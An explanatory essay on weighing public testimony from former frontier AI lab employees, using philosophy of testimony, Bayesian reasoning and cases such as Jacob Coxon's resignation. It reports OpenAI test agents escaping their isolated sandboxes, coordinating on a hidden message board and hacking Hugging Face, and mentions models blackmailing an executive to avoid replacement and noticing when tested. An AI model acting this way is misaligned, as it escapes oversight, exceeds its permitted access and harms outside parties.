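# Weighing testimony from former AI lab employees: what it can show and where it falls short

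## Why outsiders depend on former employees, and how testimony counts as evidence

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their work happens in private, and former employees are among the few people who can describe it publicly. They do so in posts, essays, letters, press interviews, legislative hearings and court cases. Reporters, lawmakers and judges must then decide how much to believe, usually without being able to check the claims themselves.

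Outsiders can test a model once a lab has released it. Labs also publish safety reports, often called "system cards", on the tests that staff ran before a release, and put out statements when something goes wrong. But outsiders can't see things like models that a lab uses only internally, arguments among staff over whether a model is safe enough to release, and safety procedures that staff skipped. Skipped procedures are especially hard to detect, because a safety report that leaves out a test looks much the same whether staff skipped the test or never needed it.

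Several former employees refer to an incident from the summer of 2026 that also shows how much can stay out of view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own over an extended period.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the basic sequence. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill under reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a model that the company never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, but agents found flaws in an internal service for installing software and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, as on a message board. Many of them had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for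 answers on other companies' computers. From 10 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they eventually ran code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Two outside organisations then examined the agents' records: METR, which evaluates frontier AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in their data, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

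People inside and outside OpenAI knew very different things during this time. Hugging Face could at first say only that an AI agent system had attacked it, and did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Inside OpenAI, a team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that alert on 26 August, based on a technical report OpenAI had just published. In early July, only people at OpenAI could have told an outsider about the alert.

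OpenAI asked even the outside examiners to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed scope also left out how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated itself. Still, most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's own 37-page report and the examiners' 91 pages, so former employees are not the only source of such information.

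### The forms testimony takes

Testimony is any statement that a speaker offers as true on their own word, whether in a post, an interview, a hearing or a court. By that definition OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is testimony too, and it needs the same scrutiny as an account from someone who has quit. Former employees' testimony mostly comes in these forms:

- A resignation post, usually short and usually on the social platform X. The posts in which Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.
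- An essay, where the writer has room for reasons and dates. Essays tend to mix recollection with forecasts, and the reader has to pull those apart.
- An open letter. More than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed one in July 2026 asking for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Others have few signers, like the letter that three researchers whom OpenAI had fired posted that October. A signature shows that someone agrees with the text, which is weaker than showing that they saw anything.
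- A confidential interview, where a reporter knows who is speaking and the reader does not. The reader is then trusting the reporter's checks as well as the speaker.
- A sworn statement to a court or a legislature, where a deliberate lie can be a crime.

All of these can mix reports of fact with opinion. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wanted to reserve the word "testimony" for the reports. In a 1785 passage that Early Modern Texts publishes in modernised wording, he contrasted a witness, who vouches for a fact, with someone giving a view on a matter of science. He held that false testimony is a lie, while a wrong judgment is only an error. He added that grammar doesn't distinguish the two, because people use the same kind of sentence for both. For example, "the team did not run the test" and "the company is reckless" are both plain statements. But a speaker can know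 the first from having been in the room, while the second is a conclusion that a reader with the same facts might not draw.

Reid's line about lies is too quick, though. A witness can report a fact in good faith and still get it wrong.

### Sincerity and competence

In *Against Gullibility*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defined a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if she is both sincere and competent. She is sincere if she believes what she asserts. She is competent if the statement would be true were she to assert it sincerely on this occasion. If both conditions hold, the statement is true, so a reader who has good grounds for thinking both hold has good grounds for believing it.

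The definition applies to single statements, so someone who exaggerates a lot can still be trustworthy about what happened in one meeting. A brilliant and honest researcher can also be incompetent, in this sense, about a decision that another team made.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence of sincerity and competence before believing someone, or may assume both until something suggests otherwise. The first view goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that all trust in witnesses comes from experience. People believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts, so trust should vary with the kind of report and the kind of witness. Hume's grounds for suspicion are still useful. He worried about witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully.

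In his *Inquiry* of 1764, Reid wrote that God had implanted in people "two principles that tally with each other", a passage quoted in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*. The first is a tendency to speak the truth, which he thought powerful even in "the greatest liars", and the second is a tendency to believe what people say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes modern versions of both views. Hume's successors, the reductionists, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Reid's successors hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless the hearer has good evidence that it is false.

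Critics of Reid's side say it permits gullibility, since the presumptive right seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger merely because the reader has no information against them. Critics of Hume's side mostly say its standard is too demanding, because nobody has personally checked enough of what others have told them to establish that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker and some other reductionists reply that the hearer only needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. But then a traveller seems to have no right to believe a stranger's directions, and a three-year-old no right to believe a parent. Some philosophers take a middle position, such as Jennifer Lackey, who holds that the hearer needs only enough reason to make trust not irrational, but that the speaker must also be reliable.

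For testimony about AI labs, the dispute probably matters less than it seems to. Companies deny many of the important claims, and a reader can't believe both sides. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a default right to believe doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, so the hearer has to find out something about each of them. Fricker also argued that a duty to stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. The two schools differ in practice when nobody has contested a claim and the reader knows nothing about the speaker, in which case a follower of Reid would believe it for now, while a follower of Hume would hold off. Holding off seems better when the claim might influence a law, since it usually takes little effort to find out who the speaker is and what they worked on.

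How to assess testimony is a harder question. Fricker would let the hearer presume sincerity while watching for signs of duplicity. She thought insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, but manner is not much help in judging a written post. Her critics also cite psychological evidence that people are bad at telling when a statement is false, although other researchers dispute it. Either way, a reader of lab testimony needs something better than an impression of the speaker.

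### Choosing between a witness and a company

Alvin Goldman's paper is about how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. Someone reading a former employee's claim next to the company's reply is in much the same position. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that such a person might have:

1. The arguments on each side. A layperson usually can't judge the technical premises, but can notice that one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching.
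2. Agreement from other experts, whose worth depends on how they came to agree.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them. Goldman counted degrees, professional accreditation and work experience here.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He stressed that an interest can distort a sincere opinion as well as motivate a lie. A lab has products to sell, and a former employee may have shares, a grievance or a new employer.
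5. Track records, which Goldman thought might be the best source of all.

Goldman argued that laypeople can judge an expert's track record without being experts themselves, because claims can become easier to check with time. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, if someone had claimed in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were using a hidden message board, an outsider could not have checked it. By the end of August, anyone could have compared the claim with two published reports and adjusted how much they trusted the speaker the next time.

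Former employees are often eyewitnesses as well as experts. Goldman pointed to simpler checks for eyewitnesses, such as whether the person was present and could see what they claim to have seen.

### How far a statement should move a reader

All of this evidence bears on one comparison: how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on it. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form in odds:

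$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a former employee says publicly that a lab skipped a required safety test before a release. As an illustration, say a reader gave the claim a 20% chance before hearing this, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance that this person would say so publicly if the lab did skip the test, since most people keep quiet, and a 3% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 30/3 = 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%.

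The 3% includes both lies and honest mistakes. Suppose lying accounts for 1 percentage point and error for 2, with the 30% fixed. If the reader learns that the speaker was on the team that ran the tests, the error part might drop to 0.5 points. The ratio then becomes 30/1.5 = 20, and the probability rises to 83%. If instead the speaker makes the statement under oath, the lying part might drop to 0.2 points. The ratio is then 30/2.2, or about 14, and the probability is 77%. An oath does little to prevent honest mistakes, so its value depends on how much of the doubt was about lying.

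A second person who agrees may add a lot or nothing. Goldman worked this out with the same rule. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for two people's assertions of it:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the second person's contribution. If Y only repeats what X said, Y is equally likely to speak up whether the claim is true or false. The fraction is then 1, and the odds stay at 10 to 4 however many such people join in. Someone who backs X up only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. But if Y looked for the test results separately, and is four times as likely to agree with X when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Goldman noted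 that full independence isn't necessary. If Y starts from X's account, searches it carefully for errors and finds none, Y's agreement is still some evidence.

The remaining input is the odds before the evidence. Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself, which means the likelihood ratio has to be larger than the odds against the claim. If a claim starts at 1 in 1,000, the former employee with a ratio of 10 raises it only to about 1%, and making it more likely than not would take a ratio above 999. Starting odds depend on what a person has already seen. Hume's example was an Indian prince who reasonably doubted the first reports of frost because he had never experienced it. Before July 2026, a former employee's story of AI agents organising on a hidden message board and breaking into another company would have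 started at long odds. A similar story now starts at much better odds because OpenAI has published an account of agents doing this.

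## Sorting claims by what the job let the person see

A resignation post or essay usually mixes different kinds of claims, and the writer is more competent to make some than others. The reader can therefore start by separating the claims and asking of each one whether the writer's job gave them any advantage over an informed outsider, meaning someone who follows the field closely and has read what the labs publish. The answer depends on what the writer's role, team and access rights let them observe directly.

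Most of what former employees say falls into six kinds:

- First-hand facts are things the speaker saw, did, wrote or heard directly from the person concerned, such as "I ran the test and the model failed." The job gives a large advantage here, and the speaker may be the only public source.
- Second-hand facts are things the speaker learned from colleagues, rumour or published reports, such as "the other team never ran its test." Office talk can be better than anything an outsider hears, but people introduce errors as they repeat it. If the speaker read the fact in a newspaper, the job added nothing.
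- Reports of colleagues' beliefs, such as "most of my team thought the release was too early," are partly first-hand, because the speaker heard what people said. But people don't always say what they think, and the speaker only heard from some of them.
- Inferences are conclusions that the speaker draws from facts, such as "management did not care about the result." The job helps if it supplied facts that outsiders lack and those facts bear on the conclusion.
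- Forecasts, such as "the next model will be able to do our jobs," benefit from inside knowledge only where the job revealed trends that aren't public.
- Value judgments, such as "the release was reckless," combine facts with a standard of conduct. A job can supply the facts, but an outsider is as entitled as an insider to choose the standard.

One sentence can contain several kinds of claim. Someone who says "they skipped the test because they wanted to beat Google" is reporting a fact and inferring a motive, and a reader can believe that the test was skipped while doubting the motive.

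### Jacob Coxon's jobs

Coxon wrote in his resignation posts of 8 September 2026 that he had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a model, when it learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic's pretraining team carries out the training runs that give its model Claude its core knowledge and abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

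Coxon spent nearly all of those three years at OpenAI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had spent four months at Anthropic, two months short of when his shares would have vested, which puts his arrival around May. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on paddo's personal blog (2026), cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July and mentions critics who put his stay at six weeks. Coxon's own figure seems more credible, since he gave it on the record and Anthropic could easily have corrected it.

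Some news outlets overstated what Coxon had been in a position to see. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) ran an Associated Press report under a headline about what he saw in three years "at the lab", but the report itself cited Coxon as saying that the three years covered his time at both companies. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher. Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic helping to make models more capable, but a reader who believed both outlets would think he had spent three years there watching the company test its models for danger. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* treated his work on capabilities as what made his departure unusual, because many of the prominent researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety.

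### Sorting Coxon's posts

The table below sorts the main claims in the seven posts. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim | Advantage over an informed outsider |
|---|---|---|
| He did pretraining research at both companies | First-hand fact | Complete, and both employers can check it |
| Executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press | First-hand fact about what he heard | Large |
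| The people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Colleagues' beliefs | Large for the people he talked to, small for everyone else |
| Many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes | Colleagues' beliefs | Moderate |
| Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly | Colleagues' beliefs, plus an inference about motive | Moderate |
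| Progress is not slowing | Inference | Moderate in principle, though he cited public evidence |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Forecast | Small |
| The Hugging Face attack made agreements between US labs more feasible | Inference | Little or none |
| Preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving models | Forecast and value judgment | None |
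| Neither company is acting responsibly | Value judgment | None on the standard, some on the facts |

The posts contain few first-hand facts and don't describe any particular decision, test or document. Gizmodo reported that Coxon acknowledged revealing no secrets. He may have seen things he couldn't disclose, but a reader can't count evidence he didn't give.

The accusation that drew the most attention, that the companies are "gambling with our lives", is a judgment. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. His complaint is mostly about the decision to race at all. Both companies made that decision in public, so an outsider can judge it about as well as he can.

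His answer to Axios is also only weak evidence in Anthropic's defence. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic compromised safety somewhere during those four months, and a 20% chance that a pretraining researcher would have noticed if it had, then his not noticing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the probability only to about 44%. A current employee's statement that they have never seen anything wrong is weak evidence for the same reason.

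A pretraining researcher should know more than outsiders about how fast AI is improving, at least for models still in training. But Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He said that things were obviously speeding up and weren't under control, and he pointed to recent results in mathematics, which the labs had announced, and to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had described at length. If he moved to Anthropic around May, he had left OpenAI well before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so he probably learned of the attack much as outsiders did.

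His forecast is also narrower than the headlines suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, describing his WIRED interview, noted that he does not consider today's systems an immediate threat to civilisation. He was worried about the systems labs would build next. Having helped to train current models gives him some basis for guessing how capable those future systems will be, but much less for guessing whether they would try to kill anyone or whether governments would step in first.

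Axios also reported Coxon's claim that models know when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The claim looks strongly first-hand, and he was well placed to see the behaviour. But a first-hand fact adds the most when nobody has published it, and Anthropic had already described this behaviour in its September 2025 safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an informed outsider would have learned little from Coxon's account.

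Coxon could mainly add information about what people in the labs think. He heard what his colleagues said and, having worked next to them, can make a reasonable guess about whether they meant it. But hearing them gave him no special insight into whether they are right about extinction.

His evidence about beliefs is also uneven. He told TIME that before leaving he had talked with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. But a researcher who is thinking of quitting over safety probably talks first to colleagues who will sympathise. He also told TIME that OpenAI was more guarded than Anthropic, which made it harder to talk candidly and to tell what executives really thought. This weakens his claim that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, because some of them may have kept their worries to themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging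 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before the posts that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". One senior exception doesn't refute a claim about "many" of the staff, but it's a reason to want more than one person's impression.

### What colleagues and Dario Amodei agreed with

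Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon within days. Nolan (2026) reported the two most detailed responses in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

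These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claims about beliefs, since Hubinger and Marks were reporting their own. They are weaker evidence about staff in general, because the two lead safety teams, and people who worry about AI are more likely to go into safety work. Marks's remark about seniority covers more people, but he would have needed to hear from many colleagues outside his team to know whether it was true.

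Hubinger also didn't quite confirm Coxon's date. Coxon wrote that AI builders think extinction possible "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, while Hubinger's figure was for the next ten years. Paddo's post summarized that figure as more than 10% "this decade", which makes the two claims look more alike than they are.

An informed reader would have thought the belief claim likely even before the posts. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. TIME noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Amodei and Sam Altman, had both signed a public statement in 2023 that named extinction as a risk from AI. The posts and replies added that staff say such things sincerely to one another, which counts against the theory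 that the warnings are marketing.

Readers may learn more from Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's missing plan for aligning superintelligence than from anything in Coxon's posts, because the remark concerns his own job and he made it while still working there. He also wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, so he evidently did not share Coxon's judgment of its conduct.

Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. His remark is hard to use as evidence because it is unclear which claims he meant. Lichtenberg also cautioned against drawing conclusions from the size of the audience. People often find a claim more plausible simply because they keep encountering it, and both true and false warnings can spread that way.

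Amodei's agreement was similarly loose. He told CNN "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. His other statements that week help to show which parts he meant:

- He agreed about the danger. His own forecast was that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported.
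- He said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, in the words that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* used as its headline. This fits Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press, although the phrase identifies no one who did so.
- He agreed that going slower would help. An extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, he said in a statement that PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted.
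- He parted from Coxon on the remedy. Paddo set Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban beside Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

So a reader can be confident that senior people at Anthropic share Coxon's fears. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right. They read the same papers and argue with one another daily, so, as with Goldman's second witness, they would probably have settled on roughly the same number whether or not it was right. Amodei's six-month forecast needs the same scepticism as Coxon's. A chief executive knows more about his company's unreleased models than almost anyone, but that knowledge covers only a small part of what would decide whether agents take over the internet.

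### What other jobs show

People in roles other than Coxon's have also spoken publicly. A safety evaluator, who designs and runs tests of a model, can say what the model did, which tests the team left unfinished, and why the team ran a test. Published papers often leave out the reason. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models, placed in a fictional company, blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). An outsider could not have learned this person's view of the experiment from the full paper. But evaluators often don't see what managers do with their results.

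Someone who leads the writing of a lab's safety reports has to gather results from many teams. That person would probably know how much time the teams had and what they were still arguing about near a launch, but would usually know the tests only as the teams described them. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of these reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the passages that TechCrunch quoted.

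Robinson's essay contains several kinds of claim. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He knew this first-hand, and an outsider would have no good way of knowing it. He also called the industry's methods for checking whether AI systems share human values "coarse". This is an expert's appraisal of something very relevant to his job, although outside researchers can also assess the published measures. His argument that trial and error guarantees periodic failures is an inference from OpenAI's public strategy. His claim that "culture is broken" is a judgment, which he supported partly with the Hugging Face breach that readers already knew about.

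His most checkable observation was that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running nuclear reactors, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many colleagues he knew. Suppose he knew the backgrounds of a random quarter of the staff. If ten employees had such experience, he would have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of missing them all. If only two had it, the chance would be 56%. So the remark is decent evidence that OpenAI did not hire many such people, but poor evidence that it hired none. OpenAI's reply, as reported by Bot Mutiny, listed improvements to security, training and monitoring but did not address the staffing claim, which the company could presumably check against its personnel records.

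Policy staff see what executives ask about, what positions the company considers and which advice it ignores. Miles Brundage had been at OpenAI for over six years when he resigned in October 2024 as senior adviser for "AGI readiness", according to The Obsolete Newsletter. OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Advising those leaders was part of his job, so he was well placed to know what they thought, but whether a lab is "ready" depends on how much preparation one thinks is enough.

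Senior employees don't always have firsthand knowledge of the matter in dispute. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team who worked on hardware, resigned in March 2026 over how the company had handled a deal with the US Department of Defense, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. A robotics job wouldn't normally involve taking part in those negotiations. She may have attended meetings about the deal, but a reader should look for some sign of that before treating her as a witness to how the company made the decision. She didn't need to attend them to resign on principle, because she could object to the deal based on its public terms alone.

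Executives have the widest view. They know how the company divides its money and computing power, and what it tells governments, though they mostly hear about individual tests in summary. A 2024 dispute shows how their view differs from a team leader's. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligent AI, wrote when he left that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He could observe that directly, but he was less able to see what every other team received or all the reasons for the decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could see much more of this, but his reply, as TIME reported it, was a commitment to do more, which isn't evidence about what Leike's team had received.

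Directors have formal power over executives but often know little about daily work, because they depend on what managers tell them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Her testimony is therefore strongest on what managers told the board and what they left out. Almost any engineer who worked on a particular training run could better answer questions about it.

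### Access restrictions inside a lab

Labs also restrict what their staff can see. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a policy under which only cleared staff could learn about certain algorithms and products. While the company was developing its model o1, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Such restrictions limit what former employees can report firsthand, but they aren't in themselves a sign that managers were hiding something from staff. OpenAI had tightened its security partly because it feared that foreign competitors would steal its methods.

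When a small team does the work, colleagues may not know about it even if no formal rule keeps it from them. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the result had surprised even many researchers at the company. If one of them had resigned a week earlier and described the limits of OpenAI's models in good faith, the description would not have matched what another team's model could already do.

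"I never saw that" and "nobody I knew thought that" are much weaker evidence at a company with tents, where only cleared employees can see certain projects. Inferences about motive are weaker too. An employee who sees a launch go ahead after a bad test may not know that another team fixed the problem, or that executives knew of a worse one. Claims about the speaker's own work remain reliable, because nobody needs special clearance to know what they did themselves. Former employees therefore help readers a great deal when they state which projects they had access to, but few do so in a short post.

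### Pooling partial views

If each employee sees only part of a company, combining many employees' views might give a better picture. Kelly Huang, Meng Li and Stanimir Markov tested something like this in *What Do Employees Know?* (2020). They used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. Glassdoor asks reviewers whether they expect the company's business to get better, get worse or stay the same over the next six months. The researchers averaged the answers for each company and checked whether the average predicted its later operating performance, after controlling for other predictors.

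The average across the employees' reviews was more informative when it drew on a larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable group. It also predicted bad news more strongly than good news. Few of these reviewers could have known their company's overall finances, but a salesperson might see orders fall while someone in a warehouse sees stock pile up, and the average reflects both.

Some standard statistics help to explain why diversity matters. If each person's estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two people have correlation $\rho$, then the average of $n$ people has an error with variance

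$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

When errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0, and averaging 100 people's answers cuts the variance to 1% of one person's. When $\rho$ is 0.3, averaging 100 answers cuts it only to about 31%, and averaging 10,000 barely improves on that. The remaining error is the part everyone shares. People on the same team share a lot of it, and employees in different jobs have fewer blind spots in common.

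For the labs, this suggests combining testimony from people on different teams and asking each about their own part. As a small example, Coxon and Robinson had very different roles at OpenAI, and both described people under pressure to go fast. That is better evidence than the same account from two pretraining researchers. Their agreement that the Hugging Face attack was alarming adds little, since both were reacting to the same public event.

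The Glassdoor result can support only limited conclusions. Researchers could check the employees' forecasts against company accounts within months, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. The study also averaged a great many people's answers to the same question, whereas a handful of former lab employees each choose what to talk about. Pooling lab employees' opinions would probably give a good estimate of whether a product launch is in trouble, but on extinction it would mainly show what lab employees think.

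### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

There are also questions that employees can't settle however much they see. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. Nitasha Tiku reported the case in the Washington Post. Lemoine had begun talking to LaMDA the previous autumn as part of his job, testing whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He came to think he was talking to a person, and in April 2022 he gave Google's executives a document making the case. Google investigated and rejected his claims, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and dismissed him in July.

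Lemoine had direct access to LaMDA at a time when few people outside Google could use it, and he published a long transcript in which it described a fear of being turned off. He had combined several sessions and edited some of his own questions for readability, but by his account he left LaMDA's answers unchanged. He saw first-hand that LaMDA produced those answers, and Google's reply did not depend on denying it.

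Lemoine inferred from those sentences that LaMDA was sentient. Engineers had trained it on an enormous amount of human writing and dialogue, in which people often describe fears, so it would quite likely produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. The transcript's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a longer transcript would have the same problem. Lemoine told Tiku, "I know a person when I talk to it." Tiku reported that he had reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist.

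Google's staff had at least as much access as Lemoine, and most of those who spoke publicly disagreed with him. Their claims need the same sorting. They could say first-hand how engineers had built and trained the system, which explained its sentences well without assuming it had feelings. But neither they nor Lemoine could observe whether it had experiences, and Lemoine complained that no scientific framework existed for deciding the question. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could hold long conversations with a similar system, but people still disagreed about whether such systems could be sentient.

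## How quickly inside knowledge goes out of date

Readers should date each of a former employee's claims by when the speaker last had access to the thing described, which can be long before they described it. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic was recent when he posted in September 2026. But his remark that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes described the company before the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds.

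Employees can also lose access to a project before they leave the company. Someone who changes teams or loses clearance stops learning about the project first-hand that day, even if they stay for another year.

Some claims go out of date quickly, such as those about what models can do, who works on which team and how staff run a particular test. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 about a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024). Even if nobody left in between, more than half of the later staff were new.

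Claims about incentives and leaders' habits usually stay accurate longer. A lab that needs revenue to pay for its computing power will probably still need it in two years, and an executive who keeps bad news from the board will probably go on doing so. Claims about specific past events don't go out of date. If staff skipped a test in March 2024, that will still be true in 2030, although the speaker may remember it less well by then.

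### A simple decay model

Suppose that a practice is equally likely to change in any month, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it is unchanged after $t$ years is then

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ (lambda) is the rate of change per year. The table uses one rate for something that changes fast, such as a test procedure, and one for something that changes slowly, such as an incentive. Both rates are illustrative.

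| Rate | Time until the chance is 50% | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 a year | About 1 year | 70% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| λ = 0.1 a year | About 7 years | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |

A 17% chance that a practice is unchanged doesn't mean an 83% chance that the claim is now false. A lab can replace one bad procedure with another. If the practice has changed, the testimony says little about what replaced it, and the reader should fall back on whatever they would have believed without it. Write $p$ for the probability that the claim was true when the speaker left, and $b$ for the fallback estimate:

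$$P(\text{true now}) = e^{-\lambda t}\,p + (1 - e^{-\lambda t})\,b$$

Suppose a former employee's statement raised a reader's estimate that a lab regularly skips required safety tests from 20% to 71%. If the employee left 2.5 years ago, the estimate should now be about 29% with the fast rate and 60% with the slow one. In this model, old testimony about a fast-changing practice adds little support for the claim, but it doesn't count against it.

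To set the rates properly, someone could list the practices a lab described in one year's safety reports and count how many still held a year later. If 10 of 20 did, $\lambda$ would be $-\ln(0.5)$, or about 0.7. Published practices may change less often than unpublished ones, though, because outsiders notice when a company drops them. Accounts from people who left at different times would also help. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Coxon and Robinson left OpenAI on four dates between April 2024 and autumn 2026. If each had described the same habit from their own experience, a reader could infer that it changes slowly.

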